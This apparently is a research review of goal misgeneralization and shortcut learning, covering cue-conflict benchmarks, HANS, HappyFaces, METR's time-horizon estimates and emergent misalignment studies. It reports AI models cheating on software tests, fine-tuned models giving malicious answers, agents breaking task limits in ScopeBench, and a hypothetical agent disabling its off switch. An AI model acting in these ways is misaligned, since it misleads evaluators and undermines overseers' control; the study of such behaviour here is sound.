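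DivDis nearly meets the requirement that testers have a way to find a proxy, since nobody has to name the background beforehand. The photographs on which its heads disagree are also likely to be distinguishing cases. But it needs unlabeled photographs in which bird and background sometimes conflict, and it may miss rules that are hard to learn. In a test with four equally predictive cues, four heads found the easiest cue with 99.4% accuracy, but their best accuracy on the hardest cue was 53.4%, barely above chance. A network trained to use the hardest cue reached 68.7%.

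### Proxies that nobody listed

Sagawa and colleagues claimed only that group DRO can prevent a network from learning misleading correlations that researchers specify in advance. They also tested it with an imperfect list of attributes on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which hair color correlates with gender. They replaced the gender label with labels for lipstick and four mostly irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they supplied gender itself and 37.8% with ordinary training. An approximate label can therefore provide most of the improvement, but lipstick is so closely related to gender that the result provides little evidence about a proxy unrelated to anything on the list.

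Success on one benchmark is also a poor guide to success on another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best method on Waterbirds, DFR, was the second worst on another image benchmark, NICO++. They suspected that the benchmarks measured different things and proposed a statistic to check:

K = log [P(worst-group labels | reweighted network) / P(worst-group labels | ordinary network)]

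The reweighted network trains with more weight on small groups, which discourages it from using the misleading correlation. K is positive if this makes the correct labels in the worst group more probable. K was 1.32 for Waterbirds but −0.47 for NICO++, where the best method had a worst-group accuracy of 37.78%. This suggests that the correlation was not the main source of difficulty in NICO++. Low worst-group accuracy there is weak evidence that a network learned the wrong goal, and DFR's failure may not mean that it failed to remove a proxy.

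More recent work has tried to rely less on a list of spurious correlations. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) observes that group labels help against "the specified spurious correlations" and proposes finding shortcuts in a network's internal features instead. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares correction methods when an algorithm supplies the group labels. One method's results sometimes differed by more than 10 percentage points from its results with the true labels. According to the study, labeling errors alone are unlikely to explain this, because a closely related method was much less affected.

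*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tests classifiers on data with the original correlation, with no correlation and with the correlation reversed, and finds the reversed data the most informative. Reversal makes reliance on a proxy easy to detect, because a classifier that follows the proxy will be wrong almost every time. In a test with handwritten digits, where the misleading cue was writing style, the two best methods improved on ordinary training by about 10% on the reversed data, and the others by 3% to 9%.

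Both 2026 studies evaluate methods against misleading cues that the researchers already knew, so their results do not establish whether the gains carry over to cues they had not listed. A direct test would put two unrelated misleading cues in the training data, give the method labels for only one, and measure how often the classifier's predictions agree with each cue before and after correction. If agreement fell for the labeled cue and rose for the other, the classifier would have switched from one wrong rule to another, even though worst-group accuracy on the groups defined by the labeled cue could improve.

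## Tests that set two cues against each other

Waterbirds has only two labels, so a classifier that misclassifies a bird on an unusual background always gives the label that matches the background, whatever caused the error. Some data sets make it easier to identify the rule behind a wrong answer. Cue-conflict images have 16 possible labels, HANS separately scores examples that follow a suspected rule and examples that break it, and HappyFaces tests whether a training method can find two rules by itself.

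### Shape against texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) asked whether image networks recognize objects by shape or by texture. Ordinary photographs don't separate the two cues, because a cat has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur. The team collected 160 photographs of whole objects and 48 images of textures, such as elephant skin or a crowd of bottles, from 16 categories. They combined these by style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another, to produce images such as a cat with elephant skin.

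They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in all. Their analysis excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category. They used only source images that all four networks in the study had classified correctly, so each network could recognize both source images before the team combined them.

The score is called shape bias:

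shape bias = S / (S + T)

Shape bias is S/(S + T), where S is the number of answers that match the shape and T is the number that match the texture. The calculation leaves out every other answer. If a network gives the shape's category for 150 images, the texture's for 450 and something else for 600, its shape bias is 150/(150 + 450), or 25%.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
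| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

All four networks chose the texture's category more often than the shape's. Guessing can't explain this, because a network that missed the shape and guessed among the other 15 of the 16 labels would pick the texture's category only about once in 15 tries.

A shape bias near 50% is harder to interpret. A network that guessed at random would match each cue in 1/16 of the images, which gives a shape bias of about 50%. A network that always followed either the shape or the texture, and chose each equally often, would have the same shape bias. To tell them apart, testers need the share of answers that match either cue, which would be 12.5% for the first and 100% for the second. Geirhos and colleagues plotted this share beside their main results and noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

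Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a network gets either cue right. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. They also tested many convolutional networks (the kind in the 2018 study) trained on ImageNet. When the networks could choose among all their labels, they matched the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21%, on average. When they were limited to the preselected categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, shape bias is 16% in the first case and 40% in the second, so how strongly the networks appear to prefer texture depends heavily on which labels testers allow.

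#### Preference or ability

Shape bias can also reflect what an observer is able to see. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told people to ignore the shapes and choose the texture's category, but they still showed a substantial shape bias. Kim and colleagues later measured how well people agreed with each other about the cues in these images, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures.

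Retraining showed that networks could have used shape. The 2018 team redrew all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%. The network's design therefore allowed it to use shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet photographs did little to encourage this. A modified network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary photographs, compared with 10.0% of the redrawn images when it was trained and tested on those.

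The two versions of ResNet-50 were also tested on ImageNet-C, the benchmark of corrupted photographs. The ordinary one had an average corruption error of 76.7%, and the one trained only on redrawn images had 77.3%. Judged by these scores, they were about equally robust, although the ordinary one mostly followed texture and the other mostly followed shape.

#### Was it really texture?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original conclusion. They argue that the texture in the mixed images carries color and bits of outline and fills the background as well as the object, which strengthens the texture cue. People, meanwhile, answered by clicking on silhouette icons. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the point about backgrounds. It found that removing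 the background texture without changing the shapes raised networks' shape bias.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. An older ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting the image into a grid of small patches and shuffling them. People kept 76% after the same shuffling. The researchers concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

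Their comparison is somewhat uneven because, by their own measurements on a separate sample, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Removing a cue also shows only whether a network can manage without it, which is a form of capability robustness. Testing which cue the network follows when both are present requires a conflict between them.

Results vary among newer networks. With a modern training recipe, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy under the same shuffling, and the models whose results were closest to people's had learned from images paired with text. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) likewise finds that, on images with conflicting cues, standard networks still favored texture while language-guided ones moved toward shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that generative models lean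 toward shape much more than traditional networks do, with large differences between kinds of object. Scores from different papers are not always comparable, since *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the median over categories instead of one pooled ratio. These results come from vision networks and are little guide to the large general-purpose models of 2026.

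### Three rules for sentences

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for misleading rules that models learn in natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and judges whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. Researchers often train models for this on MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 labeled pairs. McCoy and his co-authors suspected that models were learning one or more of three shortcuts, each of which would make them answer "entailment" too readily.

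| Shortcut | Answers "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Premise and hypothesis that break it | MNLI pairs for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | An unbroken string of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
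| Constituent | A complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

Each shortcut is a special case of the one above it, so the counts overlap. MNLI contains some pairs that break the shortcuts, but a model could account for many of them with another rule. In 133 of the 261 pairs, for example, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't.

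To test for the shortcuts, the researchers built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). For each shortcut, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They used only plausible sentences. For constructions that depend on particular verbs, they chose verbs that appeared in MNLI at least 50 times in the relevant patterns, so that a model would be less likely to fail simply because it didn't know the words.

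They trained four models on MNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM processes words in order, SPINN receives the grammatical structure of each sentence, and BERT was pretrained on a large amount of other text. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is the average over all 30,000 pairs, calculated from the separate scores.

| Model | MNLI test | Shortcut right | Lexical overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong | All HANS pairs |
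|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| ESIM | 77 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| SPINN | 67 | 95 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 51 |
| BERT | 84 | 97 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 55 |

The separate scores rule out guessing, although the last column alone would make all four models look as though they were guessing. Tossing a coin would give about 2,500 right answers on the 5,000 pairs that break the subsequence shortcut. Picking at random among the models' three labels would do better, with about two thirds right, because two of the labels counted as "not entailed". BERT got only about 200 right, which, as with Waterbirds, suggests that it was following a rule.

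A model that always answered "entailment" would score nearly the same on HANS, since every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise. But such a model would get about a third of MNLI right, so the MNLI scores rule out this explanation. The models evidently could answer "not entailed", but rarely did when the hypothesis reused the premise's words.

It is harder to tell which of the three shortcuts a model had learned. DA must have relied on lexical overlap, because it can't use word order. BERT got about half of the pairs right when the hypothesis came from a clause after words like "if" or "unless", but none when the subject and object were swapped.

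By contrast, people's mistakes were spread evenly, as one would expect from carelessness or confusion. Online workers found the sentences fairly hard and averaged 76% accuracy, with 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on the others.

To check whether the models could learn the task, McCoy and colleagues also added 30,000 new HANS-like pairs to the training data, about 8% of its original size. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and ESIM scored at least 99%. Earlier research had found that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects in other tasks, so its original failures probably came less from lacking this ability than from training that did not require it. The retraining does not clearly meet Shah and colleagues' requirement of "a little" tuning, though, because 30,000 examples is a lot and the new pairs came from the same templates as the test. On an outside set of comparisons with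 different sentence patterns, retraining raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on short non-entailed pairs but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

These scores come from models from 2019 or earlier that had learned the task from MNLI. They aren't a reliable estimate for current language models, which learn from far more text and can attempt the task from an instruction alone. Even a perfect score from a current model would be ambiguous, because HANS has been public since 2019 and its examples may have been in the training data.

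### Finding both rules

In 2022, Aligned AI proposed a benchmark for goal misgeneralization in image classifiers. Each image in its HappyFaces data set shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labeled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has "SAD", so a classifier could learn to use either the expression or the word. As with the yellow gem and the red line in the 2021 maze, which rule is correct depends on what the labels were meant to identify.

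In HappyFaces, a training method must produce two classifiers, one for each rule. Besides the labeled images, the method receives unlabeled ones that include all four combinations of face and word. The mix rate is the share of unlabeled images in which the face and word conflict. A lower mix rate makes the task harder because the method has less evidence that there are two features to separate. Once the method has produced both classifiers, a person needs to label only one conflicting image to choose between them.

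The test images contain the four combinations in equal numbers. Aligned AI set two targets: the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers exceed 90% accuracy, and the average accuracy over mix rates from 0% to 30%. Only scores above 75% are informative, because two copies of a perfect word reader would get every word and half of the expressions right, for an average of 75%. The company reported that its own method, which it had not yet published, scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 90.3% over the range.

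It compared this with DivDis, the method that Lee and colleagues had also tested on Waterbirds. DivDis keeps its two heads' answers on the unlabeled data independent by penalizing their mutual information,

I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where p(a, b) is the share of unlabeled images to which the first head answers a and the second b. Suppose that each head gives its two answers equally often. If the heads always agree, I is 1. It is also 1 if they always disagree, which is deliberate, because a head could disagree with the other every time by using the same cue and reversing the answer. I falls to 0 when they agree on half of the images.

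This explains why DivDis worked best on HappyFaces at a mix rate of around 50%. A perfect word reader and a perfect expression reader disagree only on the conflicting images, so I is 0 for this pair at a mix rate of 50%. At 10% it is about 0.53, and DivDis penalizes the two classifiers it is supposed to find. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) describes the same property with a "spurious ratio", the share of examples on which the misleading rule agrees with the true one, so a mix rate of 10% corresponds to a ratio of 0.9.

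Training more classifiers is not enough. Lee and colleagues trained two networks separately on the version of Waterbirds where backgrounds always match the birds, then kept the better one. Its worst-group accuracy was 36.0%, less than half that of DivDis. They also suggested using heat maps to choose a head without labels from the new conditions. The maps show which part of an image most affects each head's prediction, so a person could pick the head that responds to the face instead of the word.

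One objection to HappyFaces is that it tests the sorting of unlabeled images into groups more than behavior under distribution shift. A program could divide the images into four clusters, find the two that match the labeled data, and build both classifiers by pairing these with the other two. That description of the task seems fair, and it means that the score measures a training method. To find out whether an existing classifier had the wrong goal, a researcher would score its answers on the test images twice, once by expression and once by word.

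### The cue nobody thought of

| Test | Distinguishing cases | Separate measure of competence | Proxy named beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict images | Yes, 1,200 images | Partly: networks recognized the source images, but not necessarily the mixed ones | Yes, texture |
| HANS | Yes, 15,000 pairs | Partly: MNLI accuracy and retraining | Yes, three shortcuts |
| HappyFaces | Yes, half of the test images | Yes, accuracy on each cue | Yes, by the designers; the method has to find it |

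All three nearly meet the requirements, but only for cues that their designers had thought of. The dispute over texture shows how this can mislead. When a test includes only two cues, a network that follows small pieces of outline may be scored as following texture, because the texture images contain such pieces.

A method such as DivDis can run without anyone naming the second cue, but someone has to name it for the benchmark to score the result. If the smiling people in the labeled images had also stood in brighter light, a method might have learned one classifier based on expression and another based on light. HappyFaces would count this as a failure to find the word, even though the method would have found a real ambiguity in the data. Adding more heads could help, but a person would then have more candidates to check.

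McCoy and colleagues repeated the retraining with some kinds of sentence held back. In one case, the data included passive sentences paired with false hypotheses but none paired with the active forms they entail, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" with "The tourists supported the authors". BERT's accuracy on these true pairs fell from 100% before retraining to 0% afterward. It had perhaps learned that a passive premise never entails anything, a rule that was not among the three shortcuts.

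## Language models that stay capable but do something other than the task

The models that failed HANS had only three labels to choose from, so their mistakes could take few forms. A language model that holds a conversation or works at a computer for hours can skilfully do something nobody asked for, and its testers have to decide how to score that. The 2021 argument was about low scores with two possible causes, but a language model that pursues the wrong goal can also get a higher score or the same one.

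### Needless questions

In 2022, Shah and colleagues used Gopher, a DeepMind language model, to show that goal misgeneralization does not require reinforcement learning. They stress this point in *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post about their paper. They used few-shot learning, in which researchers put a few worked examples in a model's prompt and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters.

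Gopher's task was to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 by asking the user for the unknown values and then doing the arithmetic. The prompt contained ten examples, each with two unknowns (DeepMind, 2022). Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it still asked needless questions, such as what 6 was, before answering.

All ten examples included questions, so two goals fit them equally well: "ask for whatever is missing, then calculate" and "ask something, then calculate". An expression without unknowns distinguishes the two goals, because only the second requires a question. The expressions with one or three unknowns test whether Gopher stays competent under the shift, because both goals require the same questions and arithmetic. Shah and colleagues count the behavior as goal misgeneralization because Gopher kept these skills and used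 them in a conversation the user did not need.

A benchmark that marked only the final answers could have missed this failure, because a needless question does not make the sum wrong. To catch it, testers would also have had to count the questions. The example is also mild and comes from an old model. A person who had seen only those ten conversations might have concluded that asking a question was part of the job.

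### One model, three time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a harder scoring problem in June 2026. It measures how long a task a model can complete on its own, using the 50% time horizon introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed at about half of the tasks that take a human expert two hours, however long the model itself takes.

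According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times per task and fits a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of the human time. One can write such a curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When t = h, the probability is one half.

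In January, only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those 31 (METR, 2026). The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. A strong model's horizon therefore depends on its results on a handful of tasks.

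In June, METR (2026) reported that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as raising one's score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it counted the cheating attempts.

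| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. All three come from the same data, so they differ only because of runs in which the model did something other than the intended task. The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. By comparison, METR's earlier note on the measure's limitations (2026) gives a historical margin of error of about a factor of two in each direction, though it is wider for recent models.

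An invented example shows how a few runs can have such a large effect. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, succeeding honestly in four, failing in two and passing by cheating in four. With β = 1, counting the cheating runs as failures gives a success rate of 4/10 and a horizon of about 10.7 hours. Discarding them gives 4/6 and 32 hours, and counting them as successes gives 8/10 and 64 hours.

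The cheating attempts that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon must have passed the automatic scoring, so the model was competent at something in those runs. Agent B's score in the two-agent example didn't reflect its skill, because that skill served the wrong goal. But GPT-5.6 Sol's skill at the wrong thing would have raised its score if METR had not looked for cheating.

The 11.3-hour estimate counts cheating as failure, so it does not distinguish tasks the model could not do from tasks it did not try to do properly. It is too low if the model could have honestly completed some of the tasks it cheated on. Discarding the cheating attempts amounts to assuming that, if honest, they would have gone about as well as the others. But this left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, because it had flagged every run on them.

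Testers could learn more by repeating the same tasks with the loopholes closed or with a clearer rule against cheating. METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, quoted in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, thinks that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control cheating. If a model then completed the task honestly, it would pass Shah and colleagues' proposed test of capability. If it failed, the cheating had probably hidden a lack of skill.

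METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models on software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend. METR has since revised its suite, in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. More long tasks should make the estimates steadier, but they do not settle how to count a run that passes by cheating.

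### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found unwanted behavior that, unlike cheating on a software test, had nothing to do with what the model had been learning. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the data as 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with code containing security flaws. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites suggestions of violence as a way to make quick money and arguments for eradicating humanity.

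In the usual test, the model answers a few open-ended questions, and a second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. The coherence rating is a rough check on competence, since it keeps gibberish from being counted as misaligned.

#### Controls and rates

Wang and colleagues tested whether the bad answers caused the misalignment or whether any fine-tuning would cause it. They generated requests in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, then trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Both kinds of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, the subtle ones slightly more so, but correct answers did not. Another model, o3-mini, also became misaligned when they used reinforcement learning to reward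 it for inaccurate answers.

Published rates of emergent misalignment differ widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice, using 168 questions and collecting eight answers to each. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models.

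Harmless training data can also produce misaligned answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned models on aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones. The judge rated 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) as misaligned after the aesthetic training and 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) after the scatological training. Another team had reported a similar rate, 4.01%, after training on misaligned code.

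Rates this low mean little without a baseline. In Wang and colleagues' evaluation, a version of GPT-4o without safety training had a misalignment rate of 7% before they trained it on any bad advice, because of its answers in a few narrow areas. They used other questions and a stricter judge, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but this result shows that a model can have a rate of several percent without emergent misalignment.

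#### Capability scores

If fine-tuning had damaged the models, some of the bad answers might be capability failures. To check, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested the models on 228 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before and after training on insecure code. None of the four model families lost a statistically detectable amount of accuracy. Two scored about 2.3 percentage points lower after training, but with so few questions this could easily be chance.

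EMERGE, a benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, includes a check for lost capability. By their definition, emergent misalignment must reflect a real change in behavior and not a loss of capability, the distinction called for in the 2021 argument. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets and scored eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on 3,202 test items, excluding items from the same field as the training data. For 12 of the data sets, they also trained control models on the same requests with good answers, and the control models' behavior hardly changed.

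If r is the rate of a behavior before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, EMERGE reports

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Δ is the increase as a share of the largest possible increase. If a model's rate of deception rises from 50% to 70%, Δ is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

Domingues and colleagues measure capability separately, on tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. Averaged over the 13 data sets, six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their original scores. Gemma-3-4B lost 5.85 points and Ministral-3-14B lost 6.67. Ministral also had the largest average rise in bad behavior, 0.565, and they warn that part of this may reflect lost capability. But Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much capability and its average rise was only 0.217, so capability loss is a poor explanation for the results as a whole.

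Capability loss is harder to rule out for some behaviors than for others. EMERGE identifies hallucinations by comparing answers with a reference answer, so a model that had forgotten the fact would score worse even if its behavior were otherwise unchanged. The share of coherent answers also fell in all eight models after fine-tuning, by as much as 26.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B. EMERGE excludes incoherent answers from its behavior scores, so the remaining answers may be unrepresentative.

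#### One rate, several kinds of misconduct

Domingues and colleagues also tested their eight models on the eight questions that most studies use. After training on insecure code, the models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, although discrimination had risen by 0.18 on the larger test. After training on bad mathematics data, the average was also 0.00, although deception had risen by 0.31.

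The eight questions are a reasonable guide to how much a model changed overall (the rank correlation with EMERGE's average was 0.84), but they don't show what kind of change it was. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Two equally competent models with the same rate may therefore have learned different things, so separating competence from conduct isn't always enough.

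### Whether training rewarded the behavior

A misspecified reward gives unwanted behavior a high score, while a misgeneralized goal leads to behavior that the reward would score poorly. When the behavior never came up in training, the diagnosis depends on how the reward would have scored it.

| Behavior | Score in training | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher asks for values it already has | The examples contain no such questions | Goal misgeneralization |
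| GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tasks | Unknown outside OpenAI | Unclear |
| A fine-tuned model writes insecure code | High, since the examples teach it | Misspecified training signal, by design |
| The same model gives malicious answers elsewhere | None, since fine-tuning covers only code | Unclear |

Outsiders do not have the records needed to tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating came from a misspecified reward or from goal misgeneralization. Developers now train many models with rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. According to IT Brew, this can teach models to find loopholes. If GPT-5.6 Sol earned reward for cheating during training, its reward was misspecified. If only honest solutions earned reward, it may have learned "pass the check" as a proxy for "solve the problem", and METR's tasks would then be cases where the two goals lead to different behavior.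 The two explanations are compatible. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that reward tampering can be viewed as a kind of goal misgeneralization.

It is also unclear, for a different reason, whether the malicious answers count as goal misgeneralization. Fine-tuning rewarded insecure code but neither rewarded nor penalized malice in a conversation about money. "Write insecure code when asked for code" and "behave badly in general" therefore fit the data equally well, which is the usual condition for goal misgeneralization. But the training examples were deliberately bad, so it is hard to name an intended goal that the model failed to learn. If the intended goal is to be a helpful and harmless assistant, as in the model's original training, then the failure came from fine-tuning data that trained the model away from that goal. The harmless data sets used by Gupta and colleagues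 would be a clearer example, provided that the models gave more misaligned answers after fine-tuning than before.

Some results support the idea that these models could still behave well. Wang and colleagues used 200 benign examples to eliminate the misalignment that 6,000 examples of insecure code had caused. Because so few examples were enough, the result comes close to meeting the requirement that Shah and colleagues set for capability.

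Other results bear on why models learn the broad rule instead of the narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fit the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. A model's internal activations on particular questions before fine-tuning also partly predicted how it would answer them afterward, which suggests that its existing tendencies matter as well as the new data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports a more hopeful result. Its models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early usually avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of their task performance.

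A failure can be hard to diagnose even when nobody set out to cause it. Shah and colleagues regard InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained on people's ratings of its answers, as an unclear case. Such a model may answer a harmful request in useful detail. If raters favored such answers, the reward was misspecified. If they rarely saw harmful requests, the model may instead have learned to be informative as a proxy for being helpful and harmless.

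### Separate scores for conduct and competence

Several recent tests measure what a language model can do separately from what it does. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) uses one of them, an honesty test called MASK. MASK starts with statements that a model affirms when asked neutrally, then adds a prompt that pressures the model to assert the opposite. It therefore doesn't count a factual mistake as a lie.

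*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also uses grid worlds, but with a language model as the agent. An agent that keeps failing may simply lack the ability to do the task, so the researchers test its basic skills before changing the grids. Changes that kept the difficulty the same had little effect, but irrelevant objects that resembled goals influenced the agent.

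*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in separating the two scores. It has 30 computer-security tasks in which an agent has permission to test a system and must retrieve a hidden code. One version of each task measures capability and lets the agent use any means. In the other, the instructions set limits, and the agent can retrieve the code only by breaking them. An agent that does not retrieve the code may have obeyed the limits, failed to find the code, or broken the limits without success. A second language model therefore checks the record of each unsuccessful run for forbidden actions. It found 331 violations that the automatic check had missed.

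Across eight models, capability ranged from 12.2% to 81.1%, and the share of runs that stayed within the limits ranged from 34.4% to 86.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 35.6 points higher on staying within the limits. Testers who saw only the success rates from the restricted version could not have told a weak agent from an obedient one. Caldwell and colleagues regard the violation rates as an upper bound for ordinary use, because their tasks offer no legitimate way to succeed.

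ScopeBench meets the three requirements for detecting a wrong goal. Every restricted task is a distinguishing case, the unrestricted version measures competence, and the designers named a proxy goal in advance, "get the code by any means". But Caldwell and colleagues tested finished models whose training they did not control. An agent that breaks the rules may have earned reward for similar behavior in training, or it may never have encountered a task in which the rules and the objective conflicted.

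## The case for measuring competence under shift

ScopeBench measures competence mainly so that testers can interpret an agent's conduct. But a system that loses its competence in new conditions can be dangerous even if it never had a wrong goal. That is a reason to keep benchmarks of capability robustness, although they cannot detect goal misgeneralization by themselves.

### Is the damage from incompetence bounded?

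In the 2021 version of their paper, Langosco and colleagues claimed that capability failures can do only limited damage, and gave the example of a self-driving car that fails to brake. They argued that an agent pursuing the wrong goal is more dangerous if it is more capable. They were more cautious in 2022, writing that goal misgeneralization "might be more dangerous" because a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad situations, while incompetence risks only accidents.

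A calculation shows why skill could matter so much. If disabling an off switch takes 20 correct moves in a row, with four possible moves each time, an agent moving at random would succeed about once in a trillion (4²⁰) attempts. A skilled agent that treated the switch as an obstacle might succeed every time.

This reasoning applies only when the worst outcomes are hard to reach. A car that fails to brake once can kill someone. Limiting the damage from each failure also doesn't limit the total. If a fleet makes a billion trips a year and a perception error causes a death on one trip in ten million, these errors kill 100 people a year.

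One system's failure can also trigger failures in others. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) cites the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions and created a feedback loop that wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. It is debatable whether this was incompetence, since each program may have followed its rules correctly. But the damage did not depend on any program skilfully pursuing a long-term plan.

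### The crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driving system had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact.

The system classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using its record of her earlier positions to predict her path. It could then predict that a "bicyclist" in a traffic lane would move with the traffic, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. As a result, it never correctly predicted that she would cross in front of the car.

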